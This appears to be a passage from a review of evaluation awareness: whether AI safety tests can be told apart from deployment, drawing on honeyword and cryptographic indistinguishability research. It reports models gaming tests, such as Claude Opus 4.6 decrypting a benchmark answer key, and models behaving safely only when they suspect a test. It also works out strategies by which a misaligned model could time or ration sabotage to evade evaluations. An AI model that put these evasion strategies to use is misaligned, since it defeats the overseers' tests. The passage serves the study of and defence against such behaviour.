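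To test the result, another copy of GPT-5.4 compared a real continuation of each session with a simulated one. It mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra resources and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This is the best match reported for any of these methods. The team worked to strengthen both the simulator and the distinguisher, alternating between them for eight rounds. *HoneyGAN* trained its password generator in a similar contest. But OpenAI's simulator and distinguisher both used GPT-5.4, while OpenAI wanted to predict the behaviour of GPT-5.5. Blind spots shared by the simulator and the distinguisher would not show up in the 49.5%.

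### Temptations that hardly ever occur

Serious temptations are as rare in replayed conversations as they are in real use. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it. Even if the model recognised none of those conversations as a test, the evaluators would learn almost nothing about that failure.

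Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more conversations in which misbehaviour is likely, then correcting the estimate for this selection. For instance, if evaluators include a type of conversation at a hundred times its normal rate, they count each failure in it as a hundredth of a failure. Every conversation is still real, but the logs must contain conversations of the right type. The researchers also concede that the method would miss dangers that arise from abilities the older model didn't have, and they recommend keeping other tests for such cases.

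Evaluators who can't find a temptation in the logs have to create one, which can make the test recognisable again. Kissane and colleagues added their library of real materials to a scenario in which the model learns it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it, but the realism win rate stayed near 0%. Rewriting the scenario to be more detailed and plausible raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the library as well raised it only to 19.3%. The real materials helped much more in the bug-fixing scenarios, where the task was less unusual.

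Honeypots in production codebases avoid much of the artificiality of a simulated environment because the code is real. Krakovna and colleagues found low rates of evaluation awareness when they ran such tests in Google's code. The awareness they did find usually came from prompts that encouraged Gemini to act with more agency, not from the codebase. Gemini also sometimes schemed when given those prompts, so the prompts that made the honeypot informative also made it easier to recognize as a test.

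*AutoHoney* has the same problem. Its codebases are real, but the most important part of the test, the model's motive, is artificial. It comes from goals that the researchers put in system prompts, planted documents or the code itself. The presence of a goal, the severity of the threat to it and the scope of the task strongly predicted scheming, while urgency had little effect. Models usually schemed less when they recognised the test.

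Real situations can look suspicious, so a suspicious task doesn't always make a test invalid. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare pairs of real transcripts, it consistently judged harmful chats less realistic than ordinary coding sessions. When Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 generated new replies to real harmful requests, about 1% of the replies mentioned a test. The researchers therefore added harmful and unusual chats to the real transcripts in one of their comparison sets, so that a judge couldn't succeed just by assuming that the more dangerous situation was the test.

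In a related argument, Souly and colleagues defend tests with suspicious tasks on the grounds that a model should be about as suspicious of the same task in deployment. An invented example shows when this works. Suppose a model has a billion real interactions and meets a certain temptation in one of every 100,000, or 10,000 times in total. If evaluators also run 10,000 tests that reproduce those situations perfectly, the model has no better than an even chance of guessing whether a given temptation is real.

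Tests that contain a temptation should be compared with real interactions that contain the same temptation. Almost all real interactions lack it, so comparing the tests with a random sample of them would make the tests look far too easy to detect. However, if the temptation occurred only once in a billion interactions, the model would meet 10,000 fake cases for every real one. It could then safely assume that it was in a test, even if each test were a perfect copy of a real case.

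Souly and colleagues' defence is therefore weakest for the rare, high-stakes situations that alignment tests are often meant to cover. DeepMind's use of real maintenance work is one response, because a model that reviews changes to its own monitor could plausibly be given the same task again. But such tests cover only the temptations that ordinary work contains.

### Realistic to one model, obvious to another

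All these measures of realism depend on which model judges. Kissane and colleagues found that judges varied widely in their ability to detect tests. The win rate for critique refinement also varied across Claude models. After eleven rounds of revision, it was 83% with Haiku 4.5, 35% with Sonnet 4.6 and 11% with Opus 4.7. Each model judged audits of itself, so the transcripts differed, but the same method produced them all.

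Haiku 4.5 judged the audits more realistic than real chats 83% of the time, which is evidence that the two differ. Reversing each of its answers would identify the audit 83% of the time, so TV must be at least 0.33. Haiku responded to a real difference but misinterpreted it, and a stronger model might interpret it correctly.

Using the target model as the judge measures how realistic a scenario seems to the model being tested. But it also lets that model influence its own test, because a copy of it judges which scenarios are convincing. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign that any model was exploiting this, and they expect researchers could detect such collusion in current and near-future models. They didn't study the risk further.

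A test that one generation of models can't recognise may be recognisable to the next. Souly and colleagues expected more capable models to recognise their scenarios more easily. Ahlqvist and colleagues later ran a similar comparison, in which newer models had to tell real Claude Code sessions from simulations that began with the same first message. With either technique alone, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 mistook the simulation for the real session less than 20% of the time at best, compared with 38% for the best judge in the UK AISI study. The sessions and simulators differed, so the newer models' abilities may not account for the whole drop. But the newer models usually recognised the simulations even though these were ordinary coding tasks with no added temptation.

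## What a model can do with partial recognition

When a model recognises a test, the result is misleading only if the model then behaves differently. To measure how recognition changes behaviour, researchers add the thought that it is being tested to a model's reasoning, or remove that thought, and compare what the model does next.

### Adding and removing the thought of a test

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Faking*, gave 17 models 313 harmful requests, each wrapped in a role-play prompt designed to get past refusals. They measured the safety rate, the share of answers a grader judged safe. They then began each model's written reasoning with the same statement that the model was being evaluated, and let the model continue. The average safety rate rose by 33 percentage points. For QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, it rose from 9% to 98%. A few models barely changed.

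This measures what models do once they think they are being evaluated, but they may rarely think so on their own. In a second experiment, Fan and colleagues therefore gave the models clues instead. All the models read background on safety evaluations and an instruction to consider their situation. When they also had records of their five latest evaluations, their reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 55% of cases, up from 22%, and the safety rate rose from 36% to 64%. The safety rate stayed at 36% when the records were of five ordinary conversations.

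Recognition didn't always lead to safer answers. DeepSeek-R1 still answered unsafely in 94.4% of the cases in which its reasoning leaned towards refusing.

Refusing a harmful request in a chat is also very different from the covert misbehaviour that alignment tests look for. Experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research examine something more similar. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues trained models not to take covert actions, meaning misbehaviour that a model conceals. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026), the trained models took fewer covert actions but also reasoned more about being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers suppressed that reasoning and rarer when they inserted it, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from models recognising the tests. Heidari and colleagues add that such reasoning also increased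 considerably after training meant only to improve capabilities, so training against covert actions is not its only cause.

Anthropic inhibited several of Claude Opus 4.6's internal signals of test awareness, according to a system card passage quoted in a discussion in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. One of these changes moderately increased misaligned behaviour and reduced remarks about being tested. The others had much smaller effects, as did random changes of the same kind, which suggests that the disturbance alone did not cause the increase. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which mentioned tests less and misbehaved more when signals associated with fake or suspicious content were suppressed.

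Researchers can also tell a model that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. *Value Leakage* (2026) examines how models' own values bias their answers. Most of the models gave few signs of noticing a test. When the researchers added a note to the top of each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation, the models mentioned the evaluation more often and their bias fell greatly. The researchers infer that recognition was unlikely to explain the original results, because the note would have had no effect if the models had already known. Other tests could easily include the same check, though a model that half suspected a test might also change its behaviour once it was sure.

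### What the model thinks the test measures

The effect depends on what kind of test the model mentions in its reasoning. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) chose 55 harmful requests that often made Qwen3-32B mention being tested, collected 500 answers to each, and sorted the answers by what the model had written in its reasoning.

| Test mentioned in the model's reasoning | Share of requests refused |
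|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| A test of its capabilities | 42.6% |
| A test of both capabilities and safety | 54.1% |
| A test with no stated purpose | 77.2% |
| A test of its safety | 79.8% |

The most alarming requests may cause both refusals and suspicion of a safety test, so the table doesn't show that one causes the other. Zhuang and Aranguri therefore took reasoning that had not mentioned a test, replaced one sentence with a statement about being tested, and generated 50 continuations for each of 52 requests. The model complied 21.9 percentage points more often when the statement concerned following complex instructions than when it concerned the model's ability to refuse. (One passage in the paper gives the opposite direction for these inserted statements, but the abstract and discussion support this one.)

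A model that recognizes a capability test can cheat to raise its score. BrowseComp is a benchmark of difficult questions that require searching the web. Heidari and colleagues cite a report that Claude Opus 4.6, after ordinary searches failed, inferred that it was being tested, worked out which benchmark it was and decrypted the answer key. It found the answers this way on two of the 1,266 problems and tried to on 16 others.

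### Weak effects and null results

Other studies found a much smaller effect, and Heidari and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. They cite Knecht and colleagues, who found that stated awareness of a test had only a limited effect on the behaviour of open-weight reasoning models. They also cite Aranguri and Bloom, who found that stated awareness increased refusals by the model Kimi K2.5. The interpretability company Goodfire published that study in May 2026 as *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*.

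Part of the disagreement may come from differences between models. In Kimi K2.5, the change seemed to come from the sentence about being tested. Zhuang and Aranguri tried to repeat that analysis on Qwen3-32B by cutting off its reasoning just before such a sentence and letting it continue. In 66% of the continuations, a similar sentence soon appeared. The model's suspicion apparently came from the request and the earlier reasoning, so deleting the sentence did not remove it.

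Grading can also hide or create an effect. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that pushing a model's internal activity towards or away from test awareness did not significantly change how often a judge model marked harmful tasks as carried out. The researchers suspected that the judge could not reliably grade long, partly compliant answers, so they built simpler tasks where a program could check whether the model had acted. Their summary of the study, *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, reports a significant effect on safety that differs between models.

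Nayan and colleagues had the same difficulty. They gave 35 models 200 harmful requests in their original wording and in four other framings. A keyword search for refusals found a significant effect in only one of the 140 combinations of model and framing, while a language-model judge found one in 21. On average, models complied with 18.0% of the requests in their original wording, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. The models seem to have become more careful whenever the prompt suggested that the answer mattered, so a drop in compliance after a mention of grading is weak evidence that they behave well only in tests.

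The same study compared real and hypothetical versions of 2,587 tasks on a small DeepSeek model. The model refused outright in 16.5% of the real versions and 10.7% of the hypothetical ones, but it complied at nearly the same rate in both, because a rise in ambiguous answers offset most of the drop in refusals.

A model can also behave differently in a test without writing anything about being tested. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, used models trained to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a variable holds) to Python code more often in test-like contexts. They resampled the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. A Nemotron model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller Qwen3.5 model 65.3 points more often. Because the models were trained to have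 this habit, the result shows only that such a gap can persist when the reasoning doesn't detectably mention a test.

Recognition changes what some models do, sometimes by a large amount. But neither the size nor the direction of the effect carries over reliably from one model or task to another, so evaluators would have to measure it each time.

### What a difference in behaviour does to a safety claim

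Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring this with the evaluation differential, which is how often a model shows a behaviour in test-like conditions minus how often it shows it in deployment-like conditions, on the same tasks. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and its developers accept anything up to 10%. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the model schemes in 25% of comparable real cases, so it passes the test despite exceeding the developers' limit in deployment.

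Averaging results across test-like and deployment-like conditions can hide a difference in behavior between them, no matter how many results are included. If the two conditions are mixed equally, a model that always misbehaves in one and never in the other scores 50%, the same as a model that misbehaves half the time in both. To tell these models apart, evaluators have to run the same task under both conditions and report the results separately.

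Some conclusions hold even when the differential is large. If a model sabotages code in a test, it is capable of sabotaging code, whatever it believed at the time. Claims about how often it would do so in deployment are much less secure. If a task exists only as a test, evaluators can't build a deployment version to compare it with, and Vishwarupe and colleagues would treat such a claim as undetermined. Many of the rare, high-stakes temptations in alignment tests are tasks of this kind.

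They did no new experiments, and the OpenAI and Apollo results don't include the number their method needs. Suppressing a model's reasoning about whether it is being tested shows that this reasoning affects covert actions, but a test without such reasoning may still differ from deployment in other ways.

### How recognisable tests can still deter

Suppose a misaligned model notices 99% of tests and misbehaves whenever it misses one. In 1,000 tests, it would miss about ten. If the misses are independent, its chance of getting through all 1,000 without misbehaving is about 0.004%. *Deployment Awareness*, an online essay, concludes that evaluation awareness alone is a serious threat only if it is nearly perfect.

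A model that understood this would also behave well when it was unsure, including in some real situations. Juels and Rivest reasoned similarly when they suggested that even a 25% chance of catching each attempt might deter a password thief. The decoys don't have to be perfect as long as getting caught would hurt the attacker more than succeeding would help.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to examine how far this protection goes. In its example, a company runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests and deploys it for 10,000 uses only if it never sabotages code in a test. The company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is misaligned. If a misaligned model sabotaged 1% of tasks, whether or not they were tests, it would almost certainly fail, so after a clean result the chance that the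 model was misaligned would be less than 1 in 20,000.

A strategic model would choose its own rate. Suppose the tests are perfect, so that the model can't distinguish them from deployment at all, and it sabotages each task with probability p. Suppose also that it gains nothing from behaving well in deployment. It will then choose p to maximise its chance of passing multiplied by the amount of sabotage it can expect to carry out afterwards:

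(1 − p)^1000 × p × 10,000

The best choice is p = 1/1001. Perfect tests then catch the model about 63% of the time, and the risk of being caught limits it to sabotaging about ten of the 10,000 tasks if it passes. But a clean result lowers the company's estimate that the model is misaligned only from 50% to about 27%.

What a model can do with partial recognition depends heavily on what it has to lose. Kovařík and colleagues' general formula implies that if the model values a well-behaved use in deployment at least 1/1001 as much as an act of sabotage, its best choice is never to sabotage. Deterrence is weakest against a model that cares only about misbehaving.

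The best rate also doesn't depend on how often the model is used after deployment. With a million uses a day, the same model would sabotage about a thousand tasks. *Deployment Awareness* describes a more cautious model that misbehaves once in every 10,000 interactions. It has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests, and would then misbehave hundreds of times a day if it handled millions of interactions daily.

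### Waiting until it is sure

A model could behave well by default and misbehave only when it is confident that a situation is real. *Deployment Awareness* argues that this strategy is more dangerous than misbehaving at random, because it works even if the model never recognises a test, as long as the model occasionally recognises deployment and understands that such occasions will come.

Kovařík and colleagues describe two consumer products that show the difference. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected an emissions test and temporarily switched to a cleaner mode. HP's printers did not need to recognise a test, only to wait until one was very unlikely. They accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing, and a firmware update set them to start rejecting the cartridges several months later.

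The careful thief in Wang and colleagues' experiments was similarly selective, starting with the accounts where one password stood out. A deterrent that relies on the average chance of being caught fails against someone who can choose when to act.

The model also has to account for how common tests are. Suppose that out of a million opportunities to misbehave, 990,000 are tests and 10,000 are real. The model detects a clue that appears in only 1% of the real cases and in an even smaller share of the tests.

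| | Clue 10 times likelier in deployment | Clue 1,000 times likelier in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Real opportunities with the clue | 100 | 100 |
| Tests with the clue | 990 | about 10 |
| Chance that a situation with the clue is real | 9% | 91% |

With the weaker clue, the model should still assume it is in a test. Misbehaving would make sense only if the model's gain from success were about ten times its loss from being caught. With the stronger clue, misbehaving makes sense unless the loss is about ten times the gain.

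The stronger clue would barely affect the usual measurements. A distinguisher that relied on it alone would have an AUROC of about 0.505, almost the same as guessing, because the clue is absent from 99% of real cases. A model could therefore seem unable to tell tests from deployment and still be 91% sure which it is in when the clue appears.

However, a model can be confident and still get caught in testing. The stronger clue appears in one test out of every 100,000. A model that misbehaves whenever it sees the clue has a 99% chance of passing 1,000 tests, but it would almost certainly be caught if evaluators ran all 990,000. If the clue never appeared in any test, evaluators wouldn't catch the model no matter how many tests they ran.

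It is uncertain whether today's models could follow this strategy. They often mistake real work for a test, and most of their known mistakes are of this kind. A model that doubts good evidence that a situation is real will miss many of its opportunities. But a model that followed the strategy well would look harmless in tests, as Souly and colleagues acknowledged.

### What evaluators can do about it

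Whether running more tests helps depends on how often tests and deployment can be recognised. Kovařík and colleagues analyse a model that sometimes sees conclusive proof of whether it is being tested or deployed, and otherwise learns nothing. If deployment often provides this proof, the model can wait for it before misbehaving, and will pass every test, however many are run. If tests often provide proof but deployment rarely does, a situation without proof is probably real, and the model's best chance is to misbehave then. Some of those situations will still be tests, so running more tests can catch it.

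A few obviously fake tests therefore do less harm than one feature of real use that no test contains, just as junk honeywords did less harm than missing ones. Evaluators can start by looking for deployment features that their tests lack. Replaying real sessions adds many of these features, but a session that only works if it is real, such as one that makes a payment and waits for the goods, is much harder to reproduce safely.

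Developers can also make misbehavior during deployment riskier for the model. As *Deployment Awareness* points out, a strategic model's choice depends less on whether a situation is a test than on whether misbehaving could backfire and what it would gain. If developers monitor real use and retrain or withdraw a model that misbehaves, such a model would misbehave only if it judged both that the situation was real and that nobody would notice or respond.

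Outnumbering real opportunities with tests is practical only when those opportunities are rare. If a model gets ten chances a year to tamper with its own monitoring, developers can easily run 990 convincing tests. If every coding session is a chance to plant a vulnerability, and there are a million sessions a day, the same ratio requires 99 million tests a day. A model with that many opportunities can also be more selective, because a clue that appears in one real session per million would still turn up about once a day.

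The strategy requires separate copies of the model to follow the same policy, usually without any memory of earlier interactions, and a model that worked out the plan in writing could expose itself. *Deployment Awareness* regards interpretability tools as a real defence for this reason, but warns that training against visible scheming could favour models that are cautious without reasoning about it. Kovařík and colleagues cite a precedent from a simulation of digital organisms. Researchers tried to eliminate fast-replicating organisms by checking the replication rate in particular test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly everywhere except in those episodes, although none of them could plan.

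Kovařík and colleagues also consider objections to their position. Some people expect that developers will always be able to make tests indistinguishable from reality, or that interpretability will reliably detect scheming. Others expect testing to fail completely against superintelligent systems, so work on better tests could create a false sense of safety. Kovařík and colleagues regard the first view as speculation about future methods and consider the evidence for the second far from conclusive.

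The analysis also includes a problem unrelated to recognition. A model might misbehave in a way that graders can't identify, for example by planting a vulnerability that looks like an honest mistake. It could then behave the same way in tests and in deployment, and pass the tests without distinguishing them from deployment.

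## What a formal guarantee covers and what it leaves out

A proof that a model cannot tell its tests from deployment would rule out every strategy that depends on telling them apart. Cryptographers prove similar statements about their own systems, and researchers who build decoys have borrowed the word "indistinguishable" from them. The word has three meanings, and only the weakest fits most decoys.

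### Three kinds of indistinguishability

Two sources of items are statistically indistinguishable if the total variation distance (TV) between them is close to 0. This limits every distinguisher, even one with unlimited computing power, because the items carry almost no information about where they came from. *Mathematical Foundations of Modern Cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2002) gives the example of a source of random bit strings that produces the all-zeros string half as often as it should and the all-ones string 1.5 times as often. For 20-bit strings, the TV between this source and a truly random one is about one in two million.

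Two sources are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient program can tell them apart with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. The guarantee therefore covers only distinguishers with a feasible amount of computing power. The idea goes back to two papers. Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, proposed an encryption scheme in which an adversary who knows the method and sees the encrypted message learns nothing about its content. Yao (1982), in *Theory and application of trapdoor functions*, studied what information a feasible computation can extract from data.

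Two sources can be statistically far apart even when no real computer can distinguish them. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a longer one. If it turns 128 random bits into 256, it can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible strings. A truly random 256-bit string is almost certainly not one of these, so the total variation distance (TV) between the two sources is almost exactly 1. A distinguisher with unlimited computing power could run the generator on every seed and check whether the string appears. No real computer can try 2^128 seeds, and cryptographers believe that good generators have no weakness that would make a faster test possible.

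A hardness assumption is an unproven belief that a problem is infeasible to solve. In *On the Foundations of Cryptography*, Goldreich (2019) says that almost all modern cryptography depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a popular candidate, because researchers believe that recovering the primes from the product is infeasible. Goldreich had no proof that one-way functions exist, only the shared belief of many researchers. Cryptographers therefore prove security conditionally, by showing that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve the hard problem.

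Empirical indistinguishability means only that the distinguishers tried so far have failed. Goldreich warns against relying on defences against specific attacks, because an attacker acts after the designer has finished and will try something the designer didn't foresee. For example, the PassFilter classifier later picked the real password from among tweaked honeywords up to 53% of the time.

| Guarantee | Distinguishers it limits | What it depends on | Examples |
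|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | All of them | Two distributions that are known to be close | Decoys from the password manager that made the real password, with the same settings |
| Computational | Those with limited computing power | A problem that nobody can solve quickly | Encrypted messages, pseudorandom strings |
| Empirical | Those tried so far | Experiments | Most honeywords, most AI tests |

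A few honeyword schemes have a statistical guarantee by construction. In take-a-tail, for example, the site chooses the ending of the real password the same way it chooses the endings of the decoys. Most schemes instead generate decoys that imitate the passwords people choose. The flatness theorem also applies to these schemes and limits how well any thief can pick out the real password, but the limit depends on the total variation distance between real passwords and decoys. Nobody knows that distance for a real site, so the evidence for these schemes is empirical.

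The evidence for AI tests is mostly empirical too. A GPT-5.4 judge mistook OpenAI's simulated coding sessions for real ones 49.5% of the time, which shows only that one distinguisher failed. Replaying a random sample of real conversations comes closer to a guarantee by construction, because the sample has the same distribution as the conversations it was drawn from. But any change to the sample, including removing identifying information, can make the distributions differ.

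### Why natural data offers no known hard problem

In cryptography, the defender chooses a hard problem and keeps the answer, for example by multiplying two primes and keeping the factors secret. Nobody designs the distribution of human passwords, or of requests to an AI model, around such a problem. A decoy usually differs from the real thing because its maker lacked data or overlooked something, and nothing makes that difference hard for others to find. A thief with a larger set of leaked passwords may notice it immediately, and so may a model that has learned from more real code than the simulator has. There is also no proof that recognising a decoy requires solving a hard problem, so a model may be able to notice an implausible tool output without solving one.

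Goldwasser reports a theorem that two efficient programs can have outputs that are statistically far apart but computationally indistinguishable only if one-way functions exist. Suppose a researcher claims that decoys differ substantially from real passwords but that no feasible program could tell them apart. If efficient programs could produce the real passwords as well as the decoys, the claim implies that people's password habits provide a basis for cryptography. This is possible, but there is no known reason to believe it.

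Hard problems can even favour the distinguisher. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives the example of text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". If the number is large enough, and assuming factoring is hard, a language model that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time will fail to complete the sentence correctly. A much smaller program can check the answer by multiplying.

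The main theorem's guarantee doesn't need a hardness assumption. It applies to recurrent neural networks, an older design than the one behind current language models. A distinguisher is given the opening of a real text and the next k tokens, which come either from that text or from the model. If some distinguisher of limited size could tell the two apart, a slightly larger model could use it to lower the probability of continuations it flags as model-written, which would improve next-token predictions by at least a fixed amount. So if making the model slightly larger improves its predictions by less than that amount, no such distinguisher exists. Training the model doesn't require knowing what the distinguisher would be.

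But the model must be much larger than the distinguisher. Its size grows with k²/ε⁴ times the distinguisher's size, where k is the number of tokens and ε is the largest advantage the distinguisher may have. For 100 tokens and an advantage of 0.1, that factor is 100 million, ignoring constants. A smaller model might do as well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best model of a given size, and it covers only text like the training data. In an AI test, the distinguisher is often the developer's newest and most capable model, so testers can't expect to have a simulator many times larger.

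*Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) applies a similar idea to predictions made when the true distribution is unknown. A predictor assigns each individual a probability of some outcome. It meets the definition if no distinguisher in a chosen class can tell real outcomes from outcomes drawn with those probabilities with an advantage greater than ε. If the class contains every efficient program, no efficient test of observed outcomes could refute the predictions. With a smaller class, a distinguisher outside it may still succeed.

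### Honey encryption

Honey encryption shows how much a proof can achieve when the distribution of real messages is known. Juels and Ristenpart proposed the method in *Honey Encryption* (2014), and researchers later used it for honey vaults. If a thief tries a wrong password on a 16-digit card number encrypted the ordinary way, the chance that the output is sixteen digits is less than 1 in 2^74, whereas honey encryption produces a plausible message every time.

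Their method relies on a distribution-transforming encoder. In its simplest form, the encoder divides the line from 0 to 1 among all possible messages, giving each a segment as long as its probability. In a collection of 3.4 million PINs, for example, 10.713% were "1234", so that PIN gets a segment about 0.107 long. To encrypt "1234", the encoder picks a random point, called the seed, in that segment, and an ordinary cipher encrypts the seed with the password. The right password recovers the seed, and the encoder looks up which segment it lies in. Wrong passwords give effectively random points on the line, so they produce each PIN about as often as people choose it, including "1234" about 11% of the time.

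Juels and Ristenpart proved a limit on the success of any thief, even one who can try every password:

chance of recovering the message ≤ encoder error + expected maximum load

Suppose a distinguisher receives either a real message and the seed it encodes to, or a random seed and the message it decodes to. The encoder error is the best distinguisher's advantage at telling which pair it received. For the encoder just described, this error equals, apart from rounding, the total variation distance between the distribution of real messages and the distribution used to divide the line.

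The second term accounts for what the thief can gain from knowing which passwords are popular. Juels and Ristenpart treat each message as a bin and each password as a ball, weighted by its popularity, that lands in the bin of the message it produces. The thief's best choice is the message with the heaviest bin, and the expected maximum load is that bin's average weight.

If 1% of people use the most common password, a thief's chance of recovering a card's nine random account digits is at most about 1%, because the digits have a billion possible values and popular passwords rarely map to the same one. For five account digits and a PIN, the limit is about 1.02%. A thief can already succeed 1% of the time by trying only the most common password, so these limits could hardly be lower.

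These results depend on the first term being tiny, which it is for account numbers because card issuers assign the digits at random. If the total variation distance between the encoder's model of messages and real messages were 0.3, the same theorem would allow the thief a success rate of up to about 31%.

Reproducing a distribution takes care even when it is known. An RSA secret key, which people use to log in to remote servers, consists of two large primes. If the encoder treated it as any two 1,024-bit numbers, the thief could check whether both numbers in each candidate pair were prime, and only about one wrong password in a million would pass. Juels and Ristenpart instead hid the two primes in a list of more than 35,000 random numbers and had the decoder return the first two primes it found. This limits the thief's chance of success to about 1.1%, but the encrypted key takes up 4.5 megabytes.

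Human writing is much harder to model. Beunardeau, Ferradi and colleagues (2017), in *Honey Encryption for Language*, argued that methods built on simple password models could not extend to documents such as emails. Even the password models were poor. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Incrementally Updateable Honey Password Vaults*, distinguished real vaults from decoys with 85% to 94% accuracy in earlier schemes based on honey encryption. Their own scheme limited the same kinds of attack to 58% accuracy, which they described as close to the ideal of 50%. That result was empirical, and the DeBERTa classifier later reached 83.8% against the scheme on a different set of vaults. Honey encryption's theorem still held in these cases, but it guaranteed very little because the encoder error was large.

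### Why differential privacy is a different guarantee

Differential privacy, which Chauhan and Revankar used when generating fake access keys, also offers a proof that adding or removing one training record can change the generator's output probabilities only by a limited amount. This doesn't show that the output resembles real items, which indistinguishability requires. A generator that ignores its training data and always prints "password" is perfectly private, but anyone can spot its decoys. Conversely, picking entries at random from a large file of real passwords may match the real distribution well, but it reveals people's actual passwords.

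The noise that provides privacy can also make decoys less realistic. Suppose a "7" never follows a "Q" in real keys of a certain type. Random noise may raise the count for that pair from zero to a small positive number, and some decoys will then contain a pair that no real key has.

### Many observations

Small differences can add up when a distinguisher sees many items that are either all real or all decoys. Goldreich describes a standard way to bound the total difference, the hybrid argument, which starts with n real items and replaces them with decoys one at a time. Each replacement changes the probability of any verdict by at most the TV for a single item, so all n replacements change it by at most n times that TV. If the TV is 0.01 for each interaction, it is at most 0.5 for 50 independent interactions.

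How close it comes to that limit depends on the kind of difference. The table compares two invented cases, each with a TV of 0.01 for one interaction.

| Interactions seen | Upper limit on TV | Clue in 1% of real interactions and no tests | Clue in 51% of real interactions and 50% of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

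If a clue never appears in tests, seeing it once is enough to show that an input is real. When the clue is almost equally common in tests and real use, the distinguisher has to count it across many inputs, and the statistical distance between test and real samples at first grows only with the square root of the sample size.

Cryptographers can usually tolerate this growth because they start with much smaller distances. If the distance for one sample is 10^-24, the distance for a trillion samples is at most 10^-12. By contrast, Su and colleagues' password models needed millions of samples just to reach a distance of 0.1.

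In AI tests, the items are often messages and tool results from a single session, so they are not independent. The same limit still applies if each new item is within 0.01 of the real distribution given everything before it. It is not enough for each item to look realistic on its own. A simulated file listing and error message can each have a TV of 0, but if they always contradict each other, the TV for the pair can be 1.

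Honey vault schemes before 2021 were vulnerable to a thief who stole two versions of the same vault, which is possible because file-syncing services keep old versions of files. A wrong master password opened two unrelated decoys, while the right one opened two vaults that were identical except for any passwords the user had changed. The thief could therefore identify the real vault without trying any logins. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by encoding each new password as an addition to the existing vault, so that decoy vaults also stay consistent from one version to the next.

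A few known messages can defeat honey encryption as well. In *Honey Encryption Beyond Message Recovery Security*, Jaeger, Ristenpart and Tang (2016) proved that a thief with unlimited computing power can always defeat the encryption after obtaining a limited number of messages paired with their encrypted forms. The thief can use each pair to rule out passwords that would have produced a different message.

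### What a bound assumes

A bound on TV applies only to the two distributions used to calculate it, so the real distribution has to be known and stable. Su and colleagues note that the distribution of passwords can differ between sites and communities and change over time. If a generator's distribution is within 0.1 of the real one, and the real one then shifts by 0.05, the guarantee weakens to 0.15. With twenty sweetwords, the limit on a thief's success rate rises from 15% to 20%. Decoys picked evenly from all possible passwords are less sensitive to such shifts because they don't depend on an estimate of users' habits, but a popular password stands out among them even without a shift.

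The inputs an AI model receives in deployment change whenever users find new tasks for it or developers give it new tools. Before a release, the input distribution that matters most does not exist yet, because nobody has used the new model.

The guarantee also holds only if the distinguisher has no information that the calculation left out. Honey encryption protects an RSA secret key only if the thief doesn't have the matching public key, because anyone who has it can check which candidate fits. So it can't protect the keys of ordinary secure websites, whose public keys are available to everyone. Reused passwords undermine honeywords in the same way, because a thief who has a user's password from another site can recognize it among the decoys.

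The calculation behind a formal guarantee has to include everything the distinguisher can observe, so Juels and Ristenpart's definition of encoder error includes the seed as well as the message. In some early honey vaults, several seeds could produce the same password, but the encoder chose among them by a fixed rule. A thief could discard any vault whose seed broke the rule, however realistic its passwords looked.

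Another scheme adjusted its decoys to resemble the user's real vault, but the adjustment revealed information about that vault. Cheng and colleagues' attacks were 6 to 9 percentage points more accurate against the adjusted version than against the unadjusted one. In an AI test, the calculation would have to include response times, tool definitions and the state of the file system, as well as the text of the task.

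### What remains useful when the assumptions fail

Total variation distance (TV) is still a useful target for designers. If testers want the distance over a 50-message session to be at most 0.1, a distance of 0.002 per message is enough. Checking a difference that small takes a lot of data. If a distinguisher's hit rate and false-alarm rate are both near 50% and differ by 0.002, testers need about 500,000 real messages and as many simulated ones for the gap to reach two standard errors.

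A successful distinguisher gives a lower bound on the total variation (TV) distance between tests and real interactions, even when nobody knows either distribution. If it labels 60% of 500 tests and 40% of 500 real interactions as tests, the difference gives a bound of 0.2. Testers should allow for sampling error, and subtracting two standard errors lowers the bound to about 0.14.

If a model fails to tell tests from real use, that supports a narrower claim than a formal guarantee does. Following the definition in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, testers can state which models failed, what information those models had and the largest advantage consistent with the results. Readers then know that the claim doesn't cover, for example, a newer model or one that sees the whole session.

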